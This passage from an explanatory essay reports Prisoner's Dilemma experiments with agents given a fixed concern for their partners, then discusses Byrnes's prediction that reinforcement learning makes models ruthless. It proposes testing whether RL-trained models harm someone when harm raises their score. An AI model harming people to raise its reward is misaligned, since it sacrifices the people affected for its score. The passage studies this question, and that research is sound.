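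This result was close to guaranteed, though, because the agents looked only one round ahead, and in a single round defecting scores more points whatever the partner does. Agents that plan further ahead can cooperate even with much less concern for their partners. Against a partner that copied its previous move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two. An observer who saw only the agent planning two rounds ahead would probably overestimate its concern for its partner.

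The game can't distinguish callousness from cruelty either. Pairs of agents that wanted each other to lose points defected in every round, and pairs of purely selfish agents did so in 99.9% of them.

Concern also made agents easy to exploit. An agent with a λ of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that always defected, and scored almost 5 points less than it per round, the largest gap the game allows. The agent could learn exactly what its partner was like, but its λ was fixed, so its concern could not fall. People who are cheated repeatedly usually become less generous, and Byrnes's idea that a friend can come to seem like an enemy would explain how. A developer might not want an AI system to be able to lose concern for others in this way.

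These agents show that programmers can give a machine concern for other agents that works in a game. They don't show how to give a machine concern for people. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programmer can read another agent's welfare off a payoff table. No such table exists for people, so Byrnes's plan for human-like social drives has to start by finding an AI's concepts of human feelings.

### Whether rewards make models ruthless

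Byrnes expects ruthlessness to come from reinforcement learning, which neither the questionnaire training nor alignment pretraining used. Tice and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that leading developers now rely on, so we can't tell from their models whether good habits learned from text would persist after such training.

To test his prediction, a developer would need to train copies of the same model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, put them in situations where harming someone would raise their score, and count how many cause harm.

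Without a comparison group, a single incident in which a model hurt someone to get a better score would not show whether reinforcement learning had caused the behavior. Even if hundreds of copies of the model took part, they would not be hundreds of independent examples, because they would share the same training and might influence each other.
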